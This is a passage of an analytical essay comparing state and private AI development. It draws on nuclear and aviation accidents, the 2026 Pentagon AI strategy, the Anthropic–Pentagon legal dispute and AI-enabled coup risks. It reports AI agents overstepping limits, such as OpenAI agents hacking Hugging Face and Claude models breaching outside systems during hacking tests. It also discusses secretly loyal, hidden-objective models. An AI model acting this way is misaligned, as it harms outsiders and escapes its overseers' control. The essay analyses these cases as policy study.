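The US nuclear industry offers a test of whether companies cut corners for profit, as people who distrust them usually expect. For four decades utilities owned all the country's commercial reactors, and regulators set electricity prices so that the utilities earned a steady return however well they ran the reactors. From the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold 48 of the 103 reactors to independent producers, whose profits depended on how much electricity they sold.

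Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used the reactors that utilities kept as a comparison group. The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose that mishaps fell from 2 a year to 1 at the reactors that changed hands, and from 2 to 1.5 at the others. Half of the improvement then probably came from something that affected the whole industry, so the sale gets credit only for the remaining 0.5. (These numbers are invented to show the method.)

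Hausman found that safety had, if anything, improved after the sales. The reactors had fewer unplanned power changes and fires, regulators took fewer serious enforcement actions against them, and their workers received less radiation. This happened even though the reactors were producing more electricity, which could be expected to cause more mishaps. She attributes the results to the large income a running reactor earns in a competitive market. A safety problem that shuts the reactor down stops that income, so the new owners had a reason to pay for good maintenance.

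The improvement may not be real. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis for emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems in the data and method. They found a much smaller effect, which they could no longer distinguish from chance when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a comment in response. The safest conclusion is that there is no good evidence that competition made the reactors more dangerous.

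Hausman's study is weak evidence that private owners are safer than governments, because the reactors mostly passed from one kind of private owner to another. Hausman's summary calls the sellers "public utilities", a phrase that can refer to any company that supplies the public with power or water. Karney (2019), in *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation*, describes them as investor-owned. The sales therefore mainly tested the effect of a stronger profit motive.

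Hausman's own caveats make her results even harder to apply to AI. She could not measure the risk of a catastrophe, only the frequency of smaller incidents, which she presumes is correlated with it. Her explanation also depends on a strict regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. She thinks that without one, owners would take too little care, because the law limits how much they have to pay after a disaster. No US agency inspects AI laboratories the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects reactors.

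The profit motive may also work differently in AI. A reactor's owner loses money when an accident stops the plant, but an AI developer also loses money for each month it spends testing a finished model. Hausman also warns that the owner of a reactor about to close might skip repairs, because few future profits are left to protect. An AI company that expects to run out of money, or to lose its market to a competitor, is in a similar position.

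### Accidents under secrecy and deadlines

Large samples of routine violations say little about rare disasters, so people who argue about states and companies often turn to famous accidents instead.

The Hanford plant in Washington State made plutonium for the Manhattan Project and then for the Cold War arsenal. Fuel from its reactors contained radioactive iodine, half of which decays every eight days. After 90 days only about 1/2,400 of the iodine is left, so waiting makes the fuel much safer to process. In 1945, when the Army wanted plutonium urgently, Hanford processed its fuel after shorter waits and released hundreds of thousands of curies of iodine into the air. In 1949 it deliberately processed some fuel after only 16 days, when a quarter of the iodine remained, to help the Air Force learn how to detect Soviet plutonium plants.

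The people living downwind had the strongest reason to object, but secrecy kept them from finding out until 1986, when the Energy Department released thousands of pages of documents. The Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the weapons plants in 1947, also set its own safety rules. The FBI eventually raided Rocky Flats, a weapons plant near Denver, in 1989 to enforce environmental law. Rockwell, the contractor that ran the plant, later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes.

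NASA's worst problem before the Challenger disaster was its schedule. It planned to reach 24 Space Shuttle flights a year but managed nine in 1985. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the Shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching Challenger in the cold the next morning. The rubber seals in the boosters stiffened at low temperatures, and no Shuttle had launched below 53°F. NASA officials challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers withdrew it, and Challenger took off at 36°F. A seal failed, and all seven people on board died.

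The senior NASA officials who approved the Challenger launch had not heard about the engineers' objections. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated, found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while some engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. Despite the agency's many meetings, the engineers' estimate had not reached the people who needed it. NASA eventually lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

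Boeing shows that a company can fail in much the same way. In 2011 it was losing orders to a more fuel-efficient Airbus, so it decided to update its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The new engines changed how the plane handled. Boeing compensated with software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and it left the software out of pilots' manuals. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge and admitted that two of its pilots had misled the Federal Aviation Administration about the software.

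These cases show that both deadlines and concealment can defeat safety procedures in either sector. They don't show which sector has more accidents, because we would also need to know how many secret plants and rushed launches had no accident, and those are mostly forgotten. Comparing cases from different periods can also mislead. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a privately owned reactor, released fewer than 30 curies of radioactive iodine, a tiny fraction of what Hanford released in 1945. That difference is due to far more than ownership, since by 1979 people knew much more about radiation and the reactor had a containment building.

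These projects are also harder to classify as state or private than they look. DuPont ran Hanford for the Army in 1945, a private company made Challenger's boosters, and the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737. In each project, some people understood the danger but couldn't or didn't warn those who might have prevented the harm. A state AI project that relied on contractors would have many opportunities to fail in the same way.

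### The Pentagon's hurry

The best public evidence about how a military would handle AI is the strategy that Pete Hegseth issued to the Department of War in January 2026, which ranks moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfect alignment. Most of the document is about getting soldiers and officials to use models that companies have already built, so the ranking is weaker evidence that a government laboratory would be reckless than it appears to be on its own.

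Hegseth ordered seven projects, each with six months to produce a first demonstration. Three are for fighting wars. They cover simulations, new tactics that use AI, and AI agents that help commanders with tasks from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Two are for intelligence, and one of these is meant to turn information about an enemy's technology into weapons "in hours not years". The other two would give AI models to the department's three million staff and use agents in its office work.

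None of these requires the department to train a leading model. Hegseth wants to take advantage of the hundreds of billions of dollars companies are investing and the computing platform the Energy Department is building for the Genesis Mission. The accidents the strategy might cause would therefore mostly come from using models, such as when an agent misidentifies a target, rather than from training them, such as when a model escapes control.

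The strategy is still a bad sign. It orders officials to measure how quickly they deploy AI, how often people use it and how much it helps the mission, but not to count accidents. The department will rank other AI projects by speed and impact. It will review the funding of military exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI, but there is no comparable consequence for exercises that use it badly. Hegseth also tells staff to make decisions about risk as if the country were at war.

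He expects projects to improve through rapid iteration, with failures speeding up learning, as they did at SpaceX. This approach suits projects whose failures are easy to see and do little harm. It suits a targeting system much less well, and it would suit a powerful misaligned model least of all, because people might not notice the failure in time to learn from it.

The strategy is only indirect evidence about what would happen if the department trained its own models. Military engineers may be more careful than their secretary, as people who work with nuclear warheads generally are. But the same leadership would presumably set the deadlines for a military AGI project, and in January 2026 it was asking for speed. The strategy is not evidence about the habits of a civilian laboratory.

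### The company incidents of 2026

The companies' own record in 2026 was poor. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board.

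METR had data on about 1,200 agents, of which roughly 700 took part in the attack. According to *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website that explains METR's findings, at least 20 of the agents questioned whether they should take part in the attack or in other cheating. A few considered warning a human, but METR found no evidence that any of them tried to.

OpenAI responded to this accident by saying on August 18 that it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems, X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported. This gives some support to Hausman's idea that accidents cost companies money and so give them a reason to be careful. But OpenAI slowed down only after the accident had harmed another company, and an accident confined to its own computers might not have had the same effect.

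Anthropic had similar incidents on a smaller scale. In four cases, its Claude models got into other organizations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake connected them to the internet. All four tests came from the same outside partner.

Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and announced them on July 30. It missed the fourth, which dated from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found this case in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. So a leading AI company didn't know about an accident for seven months, and it found out partly because outsiders had asked to see its records.

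The company also changed its explanation of the incidents. It told Congress in a letter that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals, but later backed away from the letter. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, agreed that the company could have handled the letter better. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the models' behavior to be misaligned because the models had discounted signs that the systems were real. A developer that investigates its own accidents has an obvious reason to prefer the more favorable explanation, and a government laboratory would have the same reason.

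The closest thing to a similar state accident happened at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests companies' models. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It deliberately left the internet connection on, which was then its usual practice but no longer is. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

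The closest available comparison between the sectors in AI comes from hacking tests on Claude models, run by a government institute and by a company's testing partner. In both cases the models could reach the internet, and both tests harmed outsiders. The institute had allowed the connection on purpose, while the company's partner had allowed it by mistake. One institute and one partner are too few to support much of a conclusion about ownership, but government testers evidently can misjudge a risk that industry also missed.

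### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the danger from its own models. In the August 2026 report, which covered February to July, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the automatic filters meant to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons.

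Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other lapses during the company's research. The company trained directly on misaligned behavior while producing a model, and agents without monitoring or restrictions once had access to sensitive resources. Accidents like these could matter most if a model were more powerful, and nobody outside the company would have seen them.

In October METR reviewed the report's section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that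 its methods would detect a higher risk.

That reason has little to do with who owns the models. A government laboratory with equally limited models would be about as safe, and both would lose this protection as their models became more capable. The review is therefore weak evidence that private development is safe, and no evidence that it is safer than state development.

The review was also fairly light. The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to block publication or remove passages. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions. But the internal version contained examples that the public one left out, and these made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

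### Accidents nobody hears about

A list of known AI accidents in 2026 would include far more from companies than from states, partly because companies do most AI development. A developer that tests thousands of agents at once has many more chances of an accident than a ministry that tests a few dozen. A fair comparison would count accidents per test or per agent, but nobody has published those figures.

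The other reason is that company accidents are easier to discover. Hugging Face was free to complain that OpenAI's agents had attacked it. Companies also have customers, investors and independent evaluators who ask questions, and employees who can resign and talk. Secrecy rules would stop most of this in a classified program. Even the victims might not recognize an accident, because a foreign company that found a military agent in its computers would probably take it for ordinary espionage.

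Suppose companies and classified programs have each had 20 accidents, and outsiders learn of 75% of the company accidents but only 10% of the classified ones. Outsiders would then know of 15 company accidents and 2 classified ones, so companies would appear to have had more than seven times as many accidents. The real rates of discovery are unknown, so the published record can't show that state programs are safer. It can't show that they are more dangerous either, since a classified program with no known accidents may have had none.

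History suggests a large share of accidents at state projects can stay hidden. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at Mayak, the Soviet counterpart of Hanford, and contaminated a wide area. The Soviet government didn't acknowledge the explosion until 1989. Even ordinary regulation may miss more violations at public facilities. American states fail to report many drinking-water violations to the federal government, and Konisky and Teodoro think any bias in the missing reports probably makes public utilities look better. If so, the true gap between public and private utilities is wider than the one they measured.

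Companies also withhold information, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material, while an inspector of a classified laboratory might not be allowed to reveal that the laboratory existed.

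State projects don't have to be this secretive. AISI published its own report on its failed tests on August 4, and Anthropic's assessment appeared in October alongside another independent report. A civilian AI laboratory that had to report its accidents publicly in the same way would be easier to judge than a company that can veto its reviewers' findings.

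## Whether states or companies are likelier to abuse powerful AI

Secrecy can hide deliberate wrongdoing as well as accidents. Careful engineering does little to prevent deliberate wrongdoing, because a model that reliably does what its owner wants is more useful to an owner who wants to spy on critics, put down protests or start a war.

Governments have done all of these things many times. Companies have done them much less often, but perhaps only because they lacked the opportunity, as David Johnston's reply to Grace implied. When the British East India Company had the opportunity, it conquered much of India for the profit of its shareholders, and by 1803 it had an army of nearly 200,000 men. Parliament began to regulate it in 1773, but the British government didn't take over its rule of India until 1858.

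### How AI could replace a ruler's followers

Even a dictator needs other people to carry out orders. In August 1991, Soviet hard-liners tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev. An elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this protection. A leader with enough capable AI systems would no longer need the officials and soldiers who might refuse. This could happen unintentionally, as an army or ministry automates one job after another to save money, leaving fewer people who could disobey an illegal order or tell a journalist about it.

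Suppose, using invented numbers, that a coup needs ten units to obey and each has an 80% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If AI systems that always obey replace eight of the units, the chance rises to 0.8^2, or 64%. Real units watch each other, so one refusal may lead to others. Copies of one AI model would behave even more alike. If their developer had trained them to refuse illegal orders, they might all refuse, which would make a coup harder than it is now. The danger therefore depends on who decides which orders the models will obey.

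With AI, repression would also need fewer helpers. An OpenAI employee, writing in a personal capacity in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, points out that one percent of East Germany's population served as informants for the secret police, on top of its full-time staff. The employee also imagines a US tax agency staffed by AI, whose leaders order audits of their political enemies. Each AI agent might be well aligned and still not realize that its case was political, because it sees only its own file, while a human auditor also reads the news. This kind of abuse wouldn't require robots or superhuman intelligence, since the government already has police and courts to act on the results.

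### Heads of state and executives

Davidson and his co-authors identify three things that would make an AI-enabled coup more likely: AI workers openly loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful AI abilities.

AI systems that are openly loyal to one person are mainly a danger when that person is a head of state. A president could order the armed forces to buy systems that obey the chain of command up to the president, and could describe this as ordinary military discipline. But American soldiers swear an oath to the Constitution and have a duty to refuse clearly illegal orders, while a machine that only obeys its commander has no such limit. A chief executive can also make a company's AI workers personally loyal, but this gives the executive control of the company, which is far less than control of a country unless the AI can also build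 weapons or take over other people's.

A company's leaders could more easily give an AI model a secret loyalty than a head of state could. A model with a secret loyalty appears to serve its user but actually advances the interests of whoever had it trained that way. If it helps train the next model, it could pass the loyalty on, and if the army buys that model, the loyalty comes with it. A head of state would need accomplices inside the company, or a state-led project, to arrange the same thing.

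Such loyalties may be detectable. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only chat with the model, failed. An army that buys a model without this access may therefore have no good way to check it for hidden loyalties. A company's insiders could also hide the evidence from an inspector more easily than the experimenters did.

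Exclusive access to the most advanced AI matters because it could be better than any human staff at hacking, planning, persuasion and weapons design. The head of the leading company can use each new model for months before anyone else has it. The US government has narrowed this advantage since June 2026 by examining some models before their release. A single national project would instead give the president access to abilities that no company or opposition party had.

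AI company executives and heads of state pose different dangers. A head of state commands an army but usually has no model as good as those the executives control, and the executives have no army. Each currently needs the other's cooperation to combine the two, and either can refuse. A state-led project would put the model and the army under the same control, as would a corrupt bargain between a president and an executive.

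### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 one company, Anthropic, did refuse. The fullest account of the facts is in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling on one of the company's two lawsuits, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay the company up to $200 million over two years. The terms for military users allowed offensive hacking and analyzing foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI attacks people without a human making the decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model it had delivered.

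That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Dario Amodei, its head, told officials that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also thought AI allowed kinds of surveillance that Congress hadn't considered when it wrote the existing laws. For example, an agency can already buy commercial data about people's movements and purchases, and AI could combine millions of these records into individual profiles.

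Relations got worse when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Media reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use. But Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with him, later cited the episode as a reason to doubt that Claude would keep working in a war.

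Pete Hegseth's January AI strategy demanded "any lawful use" terms from every supplier. Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept them. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a term for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, and stop it from working with any agency. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. Lin later noted that these threats conflicted, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

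Amodei refused on February 26, saying the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

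By the next day OpenAI had its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful" standard, but the terms excluded domestic mass surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Windows on Theory. The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, wouldn't use OpenAI's models under the deal for now. OpenAI would run its own safety software on the system and send engineers to work with the military. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater". As written, though, they gave OpenAI more practical influence over the military's use of its models than Anthropic had ever had.

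The Pentagon formally notified Anthropic of its designation on March 4. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and written, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the government had relied on two laws, and the courts ruled in opposite directions.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
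| Whom the law covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | It can't reach a model it has delivered | It shapes every new version through training |
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic's criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Outcome | For Anthropic on nearly all its claims | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

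Lin also struck down Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* that the government planned to appeal.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law but held that a 2018 law gave the Pentagon broader authority. Under that law, a supplier can be a risk even if its intentions are good. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with deceit and sabotage and hadn't meant to cover a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

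On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20. That day, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own and its contractors' systems, but the wider bans have no legal force.

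### Who should set the limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and said that unelected executives should not determine the future of the armed forces. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) made a calmer version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump's agenda. He accepted that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but not that it may supply an essential military system while keeping control over its lawful uses. The appeals court had a similar practical worry, that "overly constrained" models might shut down during an operation (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

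This argument has force because Americans can vote out a president but not Amodei. A company that can restrict surveillance could later restrict the defense of an ally, and its next head might have worse principles. The court's point about training also applies beyond this dispute. If a developer can make new versions of a model refuse certain tasks, it can also make them secretly loyal. A military that depends on a private model therefore has good reason to inspect how the company trains it.

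But "lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds, because the executive branch's own lawyers usually interpret the law first, sometimes in secret. For years the NSA collected records of most Americans' phone calls under a secret interpretation of the law. In 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the program, a federal appeals court held that the law had never authorized it. A contract that allowed all lawful uses would have permitted the program for as long as the government's lawyers approved it.

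Anthropic saw the dispute as evidence that developers need to be able to refuse uses that are unsafe or undermine democracy. It agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. In its request for a rehearing, the company said the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Henderson argued in her dissent that whoever replaces Anthropic will know that it must accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

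It would be better for Congress to set limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that bind both the Pentagon and its suppliers. Neither side's conduct in this dispute is a good substitute for such a law. Hegseth punished Anthropic for insisting on terms that another company partly obtained, and Anthropic's terms would have protected Americans only while the Pentagon kept buying from Anthropic.

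Anthropic's refusal had mixed results as a check on the state. The government could still get AI from OpenAI, which was ready to supply it, and according to news reports in the court record, the NSA and NASA began using Anthropic's own Mythos model around April. But the refusal started a national argument about an obscure contract clause, and OpenAI faced public pressure to include limits of its own. Windows on Theory notes that Anthropic's earlier contract had attracted relatively little attention. If a government laboratory had built Claude, there would have been no contract to argue over. Its scientists could have objected or resigned, but if the work was classified, they might have gone to prison for explaining why.

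### Checks on companies

The strongest check on a company is that a state can search its offices, arrest its executives and seize its computers. No company has comparable power over the state. This check would fail if the company's AI could defeat the police, or if the police and the army relied on models that were secretly loyal to the company. The state is more certain to win if the models are less capable.

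Ordinary law is meant to work much earlier. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

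Neither state wrote its law with coups in mind. SB 53 covers catastrophes such as AI-assisted biological weapons, major cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control. It excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". A company that trained a secretly loyal model might break the law by leaving this out of its published framework, but the fine would hardly deter anyone who hoped to take over a country. A $1 million fine is less than an 800,000th of The Next Web's valuation of OpenAI. The whistleblower protections are more useful, because building a secret loyalty into a model would probably take several engineers, any of whom could report it.

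Lawsuits can cost a company much more than these fines and force it to hand over internal documents. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The case is about an accident, but a court could use the same powers to investigate deliberate abuse. However, because lawsuits usually begin after the harm and can take years, they can punish a company for spying on its customers but are much too slow to stop a coup.

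A company's own staff can act sooner. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyze drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. In March 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their competitor, as the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows. But employees can also use their power to support their boss. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back. Employees' power will shrink as AI takes over more of their work.

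Boards and shareholders are less dependable checks on the abuse of AI. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so its other shareholders can't remove him. The people who run AI companies also don't face elections, and canceling a subscription has little effect on what a company does with an unreleased model.

### Checks on democratic governments

Democracies have more checks, and older ones, on their political leaders than on company executives. Voters can remove a government, legislators can refuse it money, judges can overrule it, and inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US agencies, can examine classified work. The Anthropic case shows that some of these checks still work, because a company that the president had publicly attacked sued the government and won a judgment against him.

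It took six months, though, and the company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military's AI supply during a war. Judges often defer to the government on national security, and would probably defer even more if the AI belonged to the military.

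Classification weakens every one of these checks. Voters can't punish a program they don't know about. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to an NSA surveillance program, whose targets were secret, because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the agency had monitored them. The next month the director of national intelligence told a Senate committee that the NSA did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. Snowden's leaks in June showed that it did. Inspectors general are supposed to fill this gap, but Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law but didn't reinstate them.

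Governments also have legal protection that companies lack. Nobody can sue the US government without its consent. Congress has consented to many suits that ask a court to stop an illegal act, which is how Anthropic could bring its case. But it has kept the government's immunity for many claims for money, including those over combat in wartime. Company executives also have no equivalent of the immunity from prosecution that the Supreme Court recognized for former presidents in 2024. That immunity is absolute for the use of their core constitutional powers and at least presumptive for their other official acts.

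A company can share in this protection by cooperating with a government. In 2008 Congress shielded phone companies from lawsuits for helping the NSA wiretap people without warrants. Similarly, the European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whoever makes them. A private developer that sells to an army may therefore escape some of the rules that make private developers easier to hold to account.

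These checks are weakest against military aggression. Presidents have often used force abroad without asking Congress, and the public objects mostly when its own soldiers die. AI weapons could reduce those deaths and so make wars easier to start. A company might sell the weapons, but it has much less to gain from conquering territory than a government does.

A democratic state is likelier than a company to abuse AI for surveillance, repression and war, because it has the powers and the occasions to do so. It is harder to say which is likelier to use AI to seize power. A company is probably the safer owner as long as the state can still inspect and overrule it, because a would-be dictator in either one would need help from the other. This advantage would disappear if a company got so far ahead that officials no longer understood what it had, and a public project under Congress and the courts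 could then be safer. A public project that answered only to the president would have the dangers of both state and company ownership.

### Autocracies

Elections and courts don't restrain an autocrat, so the need for human followers may be the only important check on the ruler's power, and AI would remove it. A ruler whose police and soldiers were machines would have less to fear from a mutiny, and one who could transfer power to a loyal AI might not have to worry about a succession struggle. The regime could then last much longer than any dictatorship so far.

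Private ownership offers little protection against state abuse in China. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, publicly criticized China's financial regulators. Within days the authorities stopped his payments company, Ant, from holding what would have been the largest initial public offering in history, and Ma disappeared from public view for about three months. An AI executive who refused to help the Chinese security services could expect at least as much trouble, and couldn't count on an independent judge. Whether the state or a company develops AI therefore matters much less for the risk of abuse in China than in the United States.

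Democracies can also become autocracies, and an AI project may outlast the government that started it. An honest administration could build a national system under strict rules, and its successor could repeal the rules but keep the system. A future government could also seize a private company's models, but the company would have lawyers, customers and a reason to resist.

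## Where safety effort should go

The best place to work on preventing an AI catastrophe depends on who is likely to build powerful AI first, how dangerous their project would be, and whether anyone could make it safer. A state could therefore be the most likely to build it first without being the best focus for safety work.

### The value of one more unit of effort

Deciding where to work requires adding tractability as a factor in the formula for each sector's risk. Tractability is the share of the risk removed by a unit of effort, such as one researcher's work for a year.

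benefit = P(it builds first) × P(catastrophe, given that it builds first) × share of the risk removed

Let p be the chance that a state builds first, and call the chance of catastrophe "harm" for short. Work on states then does more good than work on companies if

(state harm × state tractability) ÷ (company harm × company tractability) > (1 − p) ÷ p.

With the 2025 workshop's forecast of 34%, the right-hand side is 0.66 ÷ 0.34, or about 1.9. With Metaculus users' 13%, it is 0.87 ÷ 0.13, or about 6.7. At 61%, the top of the workshop's range, it is 0.39 ÷ 0.61, or about 0.64, so work on states could be the better choice even if it scored a third lower on harm and tractability combined.

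Safety work can therefore reduce risk more when aimed at companies, even if states are the larger source of risk. Suppose, as before, that a state project would end in catastrophe 30% of the time and a private one 10% of the time. If there is a 34% chance that the project is a state one, states account for 10.2 percentage points of risk and companies for 6.6. Now suppose that a year's work would remove 1% of the companies' risk but only 0.5% of the states', because no state project exists yet and a future one might be secret. The work on companies would remove 0.066 percentage points of risk, compared with 0.051 for the work on states.

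All three inputs to the rule are guesses. Forecasts of p disagree widely. The largest measured difference in harm is a ratio of 1.29, which comes from American water utilities and concerns missed tests rather than catastrophes. If that ratio applied to AI and p were 34%, work on states would have to be 1.5 times as tractable as work on private developers to be equally worthwhile. Nobody has measured tractability, and it could favor either side. Hardly anyone outside a classified laboratory can influence it, but a clause that Congress passes before the laboratory opens might bind it for decades and cost only a few lawyers' salaries. The rule helps people find out which guess they disagree about, but it can't settle the argument.

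### How money and staff are divided now

Progress usually gets harder as a field gets crowded, because the first people to work in it take the easiest problems. It would therefore help to know how much safety effort already goes to each sector. The available figures show who employs and funds safety staff, but not whether those staff are trying to make government or private projects safer.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the field at about 1,100 full-time staff, of whom 600 do technical work and 500 work on policy, governance and advocacy. Adding up its entries by employer gives this division:

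| Employer | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta | 110 | 10% |
| Government bodies in Britain, the European Union and the United States | 136 | 12% |
| Nonprofits, universities and other companies | about 850 | 78% |

The author estimated each number from team pages, LinkedIn and publications, and called the result an intuitive guess. Several readers thought the company figures were too low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people, compared with 30 in the dataset. Researchers' employers are also a poor guide to whose AI they work on. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) employs 75 of the government staff, but it tests companies' models, so most of its work counts as effort on company AI.

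Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on November 1, lists 13 philanthropic funders that together expect to spend about $1.85 billion in 2026, compared with roughly $570 million in 2025. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Many of the numbers are guesses, some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another, and Coefficient's $1 billion may cover dangers other than AI. Even so, the total is less than 4% of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

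The bulletin doesn't divide the money between state and private projects either. It attributes $250 million of the expected total to the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, so a group that wants to audit OpenAI has a reason to look elsewhere for funding.

### Preparing for a state project

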